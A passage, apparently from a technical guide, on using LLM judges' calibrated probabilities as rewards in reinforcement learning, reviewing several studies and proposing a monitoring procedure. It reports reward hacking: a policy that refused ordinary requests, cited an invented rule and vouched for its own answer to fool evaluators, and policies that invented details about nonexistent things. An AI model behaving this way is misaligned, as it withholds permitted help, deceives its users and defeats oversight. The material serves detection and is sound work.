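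This is the same 45% as in the base-rate example, but the correction used there doesn't help here. Lowering 0.8 to 0.45 makes the score calibrated, but answers with the false claim still get the same reward as sound ones. The same is true of any correction that uses only the score, including a Platt fit, an isotonic curve or a base-rate adjustment. Estimating the base rate from unlabeled scores is worse, because the average score has gone up and the formula gives a higher estimate of how many answers are right.

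*Range-GRPO* (2026) reweights a fixed set of labeled responses to account for changes in the policy. At each iteration, it compares them with fresh responses from the policy, using features extracted by the judge, and gives more weight to the labeled responses that resemble the fresh ones. It then uses the weighted errors to give each new response a range of plausible rewards instead of a single number. This can help when the policy moves toward a kind of answer that was rare in the labeled set, but it can't do much about a kind that was absent, because there are no examples to reweight. If the false claim of having checked the result never appeared in the calibration data, someone has to label answers that contain it, and the correction needs a feature that can detect it.

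## What happened when models were trained on judge probabilities

A policy can learn to exploit a calibrated score, but may not do so in a run of ordinary length. Several studies have tested this by training models on a judge's label probabilities. The best-controlled study, published by Agnihotri and Kapoor in November 2026, includes a random-reward run and an answer-key run.

### The main experiment

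The judge was a 27-billion-parameter language model with a trained head, built by FuturixAI, where Agnihotri and Kapoor work. Given a mathematics problem and a response, it had to classify the final answer as "correct" or "incorrect". Both options had fixed definitions, and a missing answer counted as incorrect. Agnihotri and Kapoor call this a typed question. The judge answered in a single pass without writing any text.

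The training code averages the judge's probability of "correct" over both orders of the options, then converts that average into the reward with Platt scaling. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the two scaling parameters on 1,024 labeled answers written by four older models and kept them fixed during training. The values were $a = 1.036$ and $b = -0.556$, so an average of 0.9 becomes a reward of 0.85, and an average of 0.5 becomes 0.36.

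The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with Dr. GRPO on 5,584 mathematics problems for 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight responses per problem. They compared five conditions: no training, a coin-flip reward, the answer key, and two judges, which the table calls the head judge and the next-token judge. The next-token judge was the 27-billion-parameter model that the head judge was built on, read in the ordinary way from its next-token probabilities. It used the same prompt and order averaging as the head judge, and had its own Platt fit on the same labels. All accuracies are percentages, and the two AIME columns each cover a set of 30 competition problems.

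| Reward | MATH-500 | Solved in at least one of four tries | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2 | 85.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 | 837 |
| Random | 72.8 | 85.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 863 |
| Next-token judge | 75.5 | 88.4 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 856 |
| Head judge | 76.8 | 88.4 | 16.5 | 10.8 | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 89.2 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 1,049 |

The policy trained with the head judge, which had no access to reference answers, scored about the same on MATH-500 as the policy trained on the answer key. The difference was −0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −1.75 to 1.5. Measured from the random floor, the head judge produced 98% of the answer key's gain and the next-token judge produced 66%.

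The experiment gives good evidence that the reward caused the improvement. The policy trained on the head judge's reward beat the random-reward policy by 4.0 points, with an interval from 2.05 to 6.05. The head judge's policy and the answer key's policy both gained more on harder problems (for the head judge's, 2.6 points on the three easiest levels and 6.5 on the two hardest). Both also learned to write longer solutions, so the extra length probably wasn't just a way to exploit the judge. The random-reward result comes from a single run, and such runs can vary widely, but that policy also trailed the others by 2 to 5 points on the training problems from about step 20.

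### What the experiment leaves open about calibration

The head judge's policy finished 1.3 points ahead of the next-token judge's, but the interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1. That interval accounts for the sampling of test problems and answers but not for variation between training runs, and each reward had only one run. At step 50 the next-token judge's policy led by 74.8% to 73.9%, but the same head-judge checkpoint scored 74.85% when evaluated again. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better policy, and say that settling it would take three runs per reward.

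Both judges had a Platt fit and differed in the head and the training that produced it, so even a clear win would not have isolated the effect of calibration. A direct test would train one policy on the head judge's raw probabilities and another on the corrected ones. The two policies might turn out similar, because the correction has a slope close to 1 and mostly lowers every score.

The head judge was better calibrated during training. The training code checked every response against the answer key, so the researchers could measure each judge on the 25,600 responses from the policy it was training. Expected calibration error was 0.074 for the head judge and 0.141 for the next-token judge, and the Brier scores were 0.077 and 0.106. This comparison is more convincing than a test on a fixed dataset because neither judge's Platt fit had used responses from the policy it was training.

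Halving the calibration error made little difference to the policy because much of the error was a general understatement, which GRPO mostly removes by subtracting the group's mean reward. Throughout training, the head judge's average reward was 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, and the next-token judge's was 0.09 to 0.13 below.

The rest is mostly ranking, on which the two judges were closer. In groups with one correct answer, the head judge gave that answer the top score 59% of the time and the next-token judge 52%, compared with 12.5% by chance. In 57% of all groups, the answers were all correct or all wrong, so neither judge's scores could have done much to train the policy toward correctness in those groups.

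### Problems the policy mostly fails

GRPO learns nothing from an answer key when all eight responses to a problem are wrong, so a graded reward might help most on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this on the 1,758 training problems that the starting policy solved in at most three of eight attempts.

They gave partial credit for sound steps by asking the judge which step contained the first error. If the judge puts probability $q_k$ on step $k$ of an $n$-step solution and $q_0$ on there being no error, the expected progress is

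$$\mathrm{prog} = q_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{n} q_k\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

A five-step solution whose first error is certainly in step 4 has a progress of 0.6. The full reward was $r + (1-r)\times 0.5\,\mathrm{prog}$, where $r$ is the calibrated probability that the final answer is correct and $\mathrm{prog}$ is the progress. With $r = 0.2$, this solution would get 0.44.

The judge found real errors. The researchers took 800 failed solutions and had the policy finish each one from just before the step the judge flagged, and again from just after it. The policy reached the right answer 13.3% of the time without the flagged step and 6.9% with it. Including a randomly chosen step made almost no difference.

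After 50 steps of training, the policy trained on the judge alone scored 74.1% on MATH-500 and the policy trained on the answer key scored 75.3%, up from 72.2% before training. The judge-trained policy's 1.9-point gain was probably real (the interval runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points), but the 1.2-point gap between the two trained policies was within the noise. A third policy, trained on the answer key plus the judge's partial credit for wrong answers, scored 75.7%, which was also within the noise of the answer-key policy's score.

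Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the apparent shortfall on the judge's overconfidence on these problems. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, when 17% were, and this raised its calibration error to 0.11. Right answers got an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than with the answer key, which gives 1 and 0.

Part of that narrowing was deliberate. If wrong answers made about as much progress as failed solutions had before training (0.51 on average), partial credit accounts for roughly half of the 0.41. The researchers suggest recalibrating on about a hundred hard answers but did not test this. Recalibration may not help much, because lowering every score would also lower the scores of right answers, and the judge already gave 35% of right answers a probability below one half.

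### Other subjects, and the missing reward model

All the training runs used mathematics. For other subjects, Agnihotri and Kapoor measured only whether the calibration transferred. They used 1,024 answers from other models for each subject. The table shows expected calibration error before and after applying the Platt fit from mathematics.

| Subject | Head judge, raw | Head judge, corrected | Next-token judge, raw | Next-token judge, corrected |
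|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Instruction following | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The head judge's correction helped in every subject, but code remained the judge's weakest. A team whose technical questions involve code should run the code where it can, instead of relying on a judge that only reads it. The judge was also overconfident on graduate-level science, where only 76% of the answers it scored above 0.9 were right.

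The study compared judge probabilities with a learned reward model on fixed data. It did not train a policy against the reward model, so it lacks the comparison that matters most to a team deciding whether to replace one. The reward model was public, had 8 billion parameters, and was fitted to 26 million preference pairs. Every method received the same 100 labels for calibration. The table shows each method's accuracy at judging whether a single answer is correct (the first benchmark) and at picking the best of several responses (the others).

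| Benchmark | Head judge | Next-token judge | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, single answers | 73.5% | 65.8% | 66.8% |
| JudgeBench | 78.0% | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| RM-Bench | 89.1% | 84.8% | 95.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 89.4% |

The reward model did best on both benchmarks that resemble its training data, and the winners were the same by Brier score. It was also better than the head judge at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on code and graduate-level science. These results therefore don't show that judges beat reward models in general. However, a reward model fitted to a team's own few thousand pairs could do much worse than this one.

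The test is also limited in scale and independence. One run per reward on one small policy is enough to establish a gain of 4 points, but not to show which of two good rewards is better. The company has released the judge's weights, so other researchers can repeat the experiment.

### A simpler readout on smaller policies

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a reward that most teams could reproduce. An ordinary open-weight judge, Qwen3-8B, was given a solution and output "Yes" or "No" for whether it was correct. The reward was the renormalized probability of "Yes", or zero if that probability was below 0.35. They did not use order averaging or calibration.

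The policy was Galactica-125M, a tiny model from 2022, which the researchers trained with proximal policy optimization. It wrote short Python programs to solve school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the judge read the programs without running them. The larger question set in the table, GSM8K-aug, contains about 385,000 questions that GPT-4 generated.

| Source of the reward | Training questions | Accuracy on GSM8K |
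|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 21.8% |
| Answer key | 7,356 | 30.5% |
| Judge | The same 7,356 | 29.2% |
| Judge | 385,000 | 33.1% |
| Learned scorer | 385,000 | 33.0% |
| Judge and learned scorer | 385,000 | 40.7% |
| Answers by the judge model, without reasoning | 384,000 | 28.9% |
| Answers by GPT-4, with reasoning | 385,000 | 36.0% |

When trained on the same questions, the policy rewarded by the judge scored within 1.3 points of the one rewarded by the answer key, a gap smaller than the standard error with 1,319 test questions. Shen and colleagues emphasize that the judge's policy beat the answer key's once it had the larger question set, but that set had fifty times as many questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

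The lower rows are more informative because they use nearly the same questions. The learned scorer is a kind of reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, fitted to solutions labeled right or wrong. Training the policy on its scores worked as well as training on the judge's, and using both worked much better than using either alone, perhaps because they made different mistakes. A team whose reward model has some value could try averaging its scores with a judge's before discarding it.

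The judge model was more useful for grading solutions than for supplying quick answers. When it answered the questions without reasoning, its answers matched the dataset's only 49% of the time, and training on them gave 28.9%. Training on answers from GPT-4, a stronger model that reasoned first, gave 36.0%, which beat training on the judge's probabilities alone.

Shen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B on competition problems with rewards from a 9-billion-parameter judge. This model scored 1.3 to 1.8 points higher on each of three AIME tests than one trained on the same 919 problems with rewards from the answer key. These differences are small, and each test has only 30 problems. Runs that mixed the two rewards in different proportions scored between 11.3% and 16.7% on AIME 2024 with no clear pattern, which suggests that single runs are too variable to support a ranking.

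None of these experiments included a run with random rewards. Some of the policies trained on the judge alone also collapsed, and adding the answer key on part of the data prevented the collapse.

### A small judge that beat a larger one

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took the probabilities from a linear probe instead of from the next token. The probe estimates the chance that a response satisfies one rubric item, and the reward is the weighted average of these estimates over all the items. To train the probe, they had GPT-4o label 500 responses (3,766 rubric items), which cost about $2.43.

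They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 1,600 science questions, changing only the judge between runs. GPT-4o graded the final policies on 100 other questions. The middle column shows each judge's agreement with GPT-4o's labels on a fixed set of responses, measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the satisfied and unsatisfied classes.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's score | 95% interval |
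|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0.232 | 0.170–0.301 |
| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 | 0.490–0.631 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 | 0.573–0.708 |
| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 | 0.514–0.659 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 | 0.432–0.575 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 | 0.523–0.662 |

The policy trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe judge scored higher than the one trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out verdicts, and judging took 2.3 hours instead of 25. The score intervals overlap considerably and each result comes from one run, so the evidence for the time saved is stronger than the evidence for the higher score.

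The comparison also changes several things at once. The probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels, the larger judge was not, and GPT-4o graded the result. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy on the small judge's next-token probabilities, but those agreed poorly with GPT-4o (0.449), so reading probabilities from a small judge is not enough by itself. In 100 blind comparisons, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy 72 times and the starting policy 6 times. They did not compare the probe-trained policy with the one trained on written verdicts.

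The largest probe judge agreed most closely with GPT-4o but trained the worst policy. By step 800, it gave a reward above 0.95 to every response in the eight groups the researchers inspected, and the standard deviation within groups averaged only 0.0005. Its policy still more than doubled the starting score, achieving two thirds of the best judge's gain. Its rewards may have been more informative earlier in training. But the starting policy was a base model with no training in following instructions, so some of the gain may have come from learning to give complete answers. A run with random rewards would have shown how much of the gain came from this.

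### Probabilities against verdicts

The judges in these studies also differ in other ways, so the studies don't show whether the probability is a better reward than the verdict. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards directly in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 mathematics questions, and separately on 30,000 college-level questions from many subjects. They gave the judge a reference answer and had it classify whether the end of the response matched. The reward was either the judge's yes-or-no verdict or the probability behind that verdict.

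The judge was either Qwen2.5-72B or a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the larger one's verdicts. The table shows accuracy under three reinforcement learning algorithms related to GRPO. Before training, the policy scored 43.4% on mathematics and 15.0% on the other subjects.

| Judge and algorithm | Mathematics, verdict | Mathematics, probability | Many subjects, verdict | Many subjects, probability |
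|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B, REINFORCE | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 30.3 |
| 72B, REINFORCE++ | 61.6 | 61.2 | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| 72B, RLOO | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| 7B, REINFORCE | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| 7B, REINFORCE++ | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| 7B, RLOO | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |

On mathematics, the choice of reward made no real difference. Su and colleagues suggest that matching a mathematical answer to a reference is easy, so the judge's probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1. On the other subjects, training on the probability gave better results in four of six comparisons, and the average gain over all six was 1.7 points. The benefit depended on the algorithm, and there was none under REINFORCE++. Each figure comes from a single run.

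A graded reward is not always better than a yes-or-no one. Su and colleagues also tried rewards without a judge, using REINFORCE. A yes-or-no check for the reference answer in the response raised accuracy on mathematics to 57.2%, while a graded measure of word overlap lowered it below the starting policy's accuracy, to 41.7%.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison for safety training, without reference answers. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests, with rewards from Jev, a commercial judge that returns only label probabilities. One reward was the probability that a response was harmless, and the other was 1 if that probability exceeded one half and 0 otherwise. They did two training runs with each reward.

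Before training, the policy complied with 28.7% of the harmful requests in a standard test. This fell to 4.0% and 15.3% in the two runs trained on the judge's probability, and to 16.3% and 16.7% in the two trained on its verdict. The probability did much better in one run and about the same in the other. One likely reason is that the verdict produced more ties. All eight rewards were identical in 92% of the groups of responses to harmful requests with the verdict, but in only 70–75% with the probability. Training on the verdict also increased the share of responses that were harmful but that the judge confidently passed, while training on the probability reduced it.

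Both rewards made the policy less helpful on ordinary requests. Policies trained on the probability won 23% and 34% of comparisons with the starting policy. The probability gave a graded score, but the judge's question still covered only part of what the developers wanted. Adding a judge's helpfulness score to the reward on harmless prompts raised these win rates to 59% and 53%, and compliance with harmful requests fell to 1.7% and 3.3%.

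### A strong judge teaching a weak policy

The studies consistently show that training on a judge's probabilities can improve a policy considerably. In the two studies that compared this with training on an answer key without showing the judge any reference answers, the results were close. The studies also suggest that using the judge's probability as the reward instead of its verdict sometimes helps and seldom does much harm. However, most of the judges were far more capable than the policies trained on their outputs.

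| Study | Policy | Judge | Random-reward run? | Answer-key run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | 1.7B | 27B | Yes | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | 125M to 6.7B | 8B or 9B | No | Yes |
| Xie and colleagues | 4B | 0.6B to 8B; probes trained on GPT-4o's labels | No | No |
| Su and colleagues | 7B | 72B, or 7B trained on its verdicts | No | A rule-based check |
| Lee, Moon and colleagues | 7B and 8B | Commercial, size not given | No | No |

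A judge that can solve the problems passes some of that ability to the policy through its scores. The results may therefore not apply well to a team whose policy is already about as good as any judge it can get. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their comparison with a next-token judge controls for judge size, but both judges were about 16 times the size of the policy.

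A small judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. The probe judge in the study by Xie and colleagues was smaller than its policy, but its standard for when a rubric item was satisfied came from GPT-4o. Su and colleagues' trained policies scored higher than their 72-billion-parameter judge did when it answered the questions itself (at best 31.2%, compared with 22.6% for the judge, on the college subjects). The policies' extra knowledge probably came from the reference answers.

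Earlier work reached mixed conclusions about how much the judge's strength matters. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) studied pipelines that fine-tuned a policy on answers from one model, such as GPT-3.5, then used a stronger one, such as GPT-4, as the judge. Almost all of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from that difference in strength, and fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone worked better. But *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) found that the size of the model giving feedback made little difference to a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. In some cases, a 125-million-parameter model trained for the task gave better feedback than a prompted GPT-4. Both papers used models that are now very old.

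More recent experiments suggest that a stronger judge helps but is not essential. In the mathematics experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, a policy judged by a copy of itself gained about half as much as one with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Zhang and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 20-billion-parameter one from another model family. With true-or-false verdicts, switching to the larger judge changed Qwen3-1.7B's scores by less than one point out of 100 on each of the four tests, and one score fell slightly. With ratings from 0 to 10, the larger judge raised all four scores, by 1.1 to 3.4 points. A stronger judge's ratings may contain information that a true-or-false verdict loses, which would be a reason to keep graded scores.

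Supervised fine-tuning of the policy on answers written by the judge would help a team separate the value of the reward from the value of a strong teacher. In the study that rewarded responses for passing as the judge's own, this fine-tuning came within three points of training on the judge's reward in every subject. If it comes as close in the team's pilot, the team can skip reinforcement learning. The case for training on the judge's probabilities is stronger if the judge's reward does clearly better, or if the judge is no better than the policy at writing answers.

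## How a judge reward fails during training, and how to detect it

Agnihotri and Kapoor's main runs lasted 100 steps, which may be too short for a policy to find its judge's weaknesses. In a study with runs of up to 1,200 steps, the most serious failure appeared only after about step 700. The reward usually keeps rising while quality stalls or falls, so to detect a failure the team needs measurements that don't come from the judge.

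### Rising reward and falling quality

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied overoptimization with a reward much like the team's. Their judges scored each response from 0 to 9, and the reward was the expected score under the judge's probabilities. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples scored by the gold evaluator, an open-weight reasoning model called gpt-oss-120b. Answer-only judges learned to give a score immediately. Reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning, and the researchers then trained them further with GRPO.

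The researchers then used these judges to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. With answer-only judges, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge, but their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1.

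The judges' accuracy on fixed data would not have predicted which runs failed. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold evaluator (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect) and what happened to the gold score late in training.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, answer-only, with the gold evaluator's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
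| 8B, reasoning, GRPO without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO without imitation | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Rose |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Rose |

The 4-billion-parameter judge in the last row agreed with the gold evaluator less often than either 14-billion-parameter judge. The policies trained with it ended with far higher gold scores, but those scores were misleading.

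### When the evaluator is misled too

With the reasoning judges in the last two rows, gold scores climbed slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then rose sharply. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these policies, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, justified the refusal with an invented rule, and added text vouching for its own answer. The gold evaluator gave these responses high scores, even though its prompt already included an instruction to mark down responses crafted to win a high score. Several attempts to strengthen the prompt didn't help.

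The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on creative writing, which put it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2% on hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8%. The policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower. All of these evaluators date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may resist this trick, but training against a newer judge would still reward any trick that works on it.

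In an earlier study, Raychev and colleagues found the opposite, that answer-only judges produced better policies. In both studies, the judges that produced the better policies worked the same way as the gold evaluator, which was an answer-only judge in the earlier study and a reasoning model in this one. This similarity may explain both results. A judge that has learned to imitate the evaluator may share its blind spots, so a policy that exploits the judge will also exploit the evaluator. The failure of the reasoning judges that skipped the imitation stage fits this explanation, though neither study tested it directly.

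The evaluator should therefore not be the model that taught the judge. People also have to read some of the responses, because an automatic evaluator is not enough, even one from another company. An implausibly large gain, or a sudden jump late in the run, is a reason to read more of them immediately.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

A policy that fluently makes things up is harder to notice than one that refuses every request. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama, each right on 79.8% of held-out pairs. The researchers then asked the policies 300 factual questions and about 300 questions on studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist.

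| Policy | Reward model | Correct | Left unanswered | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The first two percentages are for the factual questions and the last is for the nonexistent things. The two reward models had the same pairwise accuracy but caused opposite faults. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific claims, and its policies learned to make them whether or not they were true. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and its policies learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it. The policies' accuracy fell in all four cases.

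The gold score did not reveal that the policy was describing things that don't exist. Wang and colleagues used two stronger reward models as the gold evaluator, and its score on ordinary prompts rose and then leveled off. Ordinary prompts seldom ask about things that don't exist, so special questions were needed to expose the problem. The team could write a hundred questions about made-up software functions and settings, and track how often the policy describes them as if they were real.

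These experiments used reward models, but a judge that can't check a claim can have the same problem. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes models that write slides and interactive web pages for teaching, reports a case where the reward relied on vision-language models that rated screenshots. In one round of training, games made up a third of the prompts, and the policy's score on games fell by 12.1 points. The games looked polished but often didn't respond when someone tried to play them.

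The developers added a program that operates each page's controls, and gave zero reward to pages that failed its basic checks. When they retrained from the same checkpoint on the same data, the game score rose by 5.8 points instead. Under the new measurement, a larger model trained on the old reward scored 18.8 on games, while its counterpart trained on the new reward scored 57.6. The screenshot judges' scores had reflected only about a quarter of the damage to the larger model's games. This is strong evidence for using a program to check whatever a program can check. For technical answers, that would include running the code and confirming that every function the answer mentions exists.

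### Scores that stop varying

A judge can also fail by giving nearly every response a high score. The mean reward is then high and steady, which looks healthy, but the scores within each group barely differ, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from them.

*Correct Is Not Enough* works out what happens when such a judge is only part of the reward. In its setup, the policy writes a plan and a frozen model uses the plan to write code. Half of the reward comes from whether the code passes its tests. The other half is the judge's score for the plan, multiplied by how much the plan raises the frozen model's chance of passing. Write $q_i$ for that chance with plan $i$ and $q_0$ for the chance with no plan. If the judge gives every plan the same score $c$, the expected reward is

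$$\tfrac{1}{2}q_i + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(q_i - q_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+c)\,q_i - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,q_0$$

The last term is the same for every plan in the group, so the reward ranks the plans exactly as the tests alone would.

In one case, a prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged plans. At that rate, if scores were independent, about 69% of groups of eight would be entirely tied. The final system trained with this judge solved 51.5% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% when training used only the tests. With a small scorer trained to tell sound plans from deliberately flawed versions, the system solved 54.9%.

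Rewriting the judge's prompt may be enough to fix the problem. *CogEvol* used its judge to rate 500 pages from one untrained model for scientific correctness, and 91% got the maximum score of 5. Rewriting the prompts to describe what each score means cut that share to 3% and lowered the mean score from 4.88 to 3.54. Because a judge can become stricter without getting better at telling good pages from bad, *CogEvol* also compared the judge's scores with a person's ratings of 128 pages. The rank correlation rose from 0.67 to 0.74.

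The team should run this check on the policy's own responses before training and repeat it during the run, because saturation can develop later, as it may have done with the largest probe judge in Xie and colleagues' experiments. For a judge that outputs probabilities, the team should measure the standard deviation within groups rather than the tie rate. To estimate the judge's noise, the team can score the same responses again with a reworded prompt. If rewording changes the scores by as much as they differ within a group, most of the ranking is noise.

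Standard GRPO makes this worse by enlarging tiny differences. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes an experimental run that limited the effect by dividing by the group's standard deviation or 0.05, whichever was larger. With this floor, scores of 0.981, 0.980, 0.980 and 0.979 give a largest advantage of 0.02 instead of 1.4. The right floor depends on the reward's scale and noise.

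### Drift in format, language and length

Training can change any property of the responses that the reward ignores. The same report describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI trained a model for English and eight Indian languages against a judge that compared pairs of responses. Scores rose by 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge, but fell by 24 to 38 points on reading questions that call for a short phrase from a passage. The model still found the right phrase about as often, but it had started putting the phrase in a sentence, which lowered the response's overlap with the reference answer.

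Translation suffered more. When the task called for English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the source text instead of translating it. Such drift can also have causes other than the judge. In a separate run that rewarded only checkable tasks such as mathematics, the share of Indian-language reading questions that the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. In both cases the reward covered too little of what the developers wanted.

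Controlling length also had side effects. The judge couldn't see the model's hidden reasoning, so the developers tried a bonus for the shortest reasoning. Average reasoning length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. A reward for staying near a target length still cut reasoning by 60% and lowered competition mathematics scores by more than 25 points. The developers settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous limit. The team could do the same for answer length, since a limit discourages padding without rewarding the policy for shortening answers that are already a reasonable length.

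The team should also check that the judge gives a usable verdict. Gnani.AI's judge fell from 88.3% to 83.7% on JudgeBench when its output was limited to 4,096 tokens, because some of its reasoning was cut off before the verdict. If the judge answers in one token, the team should log the total probability it gives to the permitted labels throughout the run, because this can fall as the policy's responses become more unusual.

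If training removes a useful behavior, the team may be able to restore it without restarting training. Gnani.AI used the model from before judge training as a teacher. The newer model wrote responses, and training moved its next-token probabilities toward the teacher's. This recovered 81% of the losses across the six affected benchmarks and kept all of the general-knowledge gain and about three quarters of the coding gain, but it lowered an instruction-following score by 2.6 points. Averaging the weights of the two models took less compute but recovered only 41% of the loss on reading questions, compared with 84% for the teacher method.

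### Preference for familiar text

Judges tend to favor text like their own. Wang and colleagues measured a related effect in reward models, which overrated responses from a policy in their own model family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations compared with reward models from other families. This bias was present before any optimization and barely changed when the researchers picked the best of up to 256 responses. Reinforcement learning also didn't exploit a reward model from the policy's own family any more than one from another family.

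That is mildly reassuring for training, because a constant premium applies equally to every response in a GRPO group and so has no effect. A preference for some of the policy's responses over others would still have an effect, and could steadily move the policy toward the judge's style. An evaluator from the judge's family would then probably score the change as an improvement. The team should choose an evaluator from a different family and, when comparing two policies, check whether one resembles the evaluator more closely.

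Judges can also give undeserved scores to empty or nearly empty responses, so a program should reject these before the judge scores them.

### A monitoring procedure

Before the run, the team sets aside several hundred prompts to use only for audits and decides who will assess the answers. For technical questions, the best auditors are staff who can run code and look things up. They shouldn't see the rewards. Mixing in some answers from the starting policy without telling them also helps, because a change in how they grade those answers would show that their standards have shifted. If an answer takes ten minutes to check, 100 answers take about 17 hours, so a model from another family can do additional audits between the human ones.

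At each audit, the policy writes new answers to the reserved prompts, and the staff check a random sample of them. They should also read the ten or twenty answers with the highest rewards, which are the most likely to contain a trick. The accuracy estimate must exclude those answers because they are not a random sample.

The training code can track the other signals at every step. The thresholds in this table are rough suggestions that the team should adjust after its pilot runs.

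| Signal | Warning sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward minus audited accuracy | Three standard errors above its starting value | Pause and audit more answers |
| Reward of right answers minus reward of wrong ones | Half its starting value | Stop using this judge until someone has examined its errors |
| Median length | A change of 50% without better audited accuracy | Read samples; consider a length limit |
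| Standard deviation within groups | No larger than the judge's own noise | Use harder prompts or a more detailed judge prompt |
| Judge's probability on permitted labels, or share of complete verdicts | A fall of 5 percentage points | Inspect the responses that cause it |
| Refusals, wrong language, broken format | A rise of 5 percentage points | Add a check by program |
| Invented details about nonexistent things | Any clear rise | Add such questions to the training prompts, with a reward for admitting ignorance |

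A team that uses several reward sources should track each one separately. Gnani.AI tried to limit drift by having programs score 30% of the prompts, but the training code discarded groups in which all 16 responses passed or all failed. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the group is discarded with probability $p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$, which is 72% for a problem it solves 98% of the time. As a result, programs scored only about 20% of the groups that affected training. The developers didn't notice at first because they were monitoring only the groups that the judge scored.

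### A worked audit

Suppose the reward is the judge's calibrated probability of "correct". By step 400, the mean reward over thousands of responses has risen from 0.55 to 0.80. Staff checked 100 random answers at the start and found 54 right, and they find 60 right in another 100 at step 400.

The gap between reward and accuracy has grown from 0.01 to 0.20. The standard error of the latest accuracy is

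$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100}} = 0.049$$

so the gap is about four standard errors, far too large to put down to chance. The judge now overrates the policy's answers.

The audit gives much weaker evidence about whether the policy has improved. If the two audits used different questions, the rise of 6 points has a standard error of 7. Reusing the same 100 questions would reduce that error. For example, if 13 answers went from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong, the standard error would be 4.4 points, but the rise would still be compatible with no improvement.

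Wang and colleagues use a measure that they call the capture index to express how much of a gain in reward has no counterpart in quality. It is one minus the gain in the gold score divided by the gain in reward, with both on the same scale. Here it is

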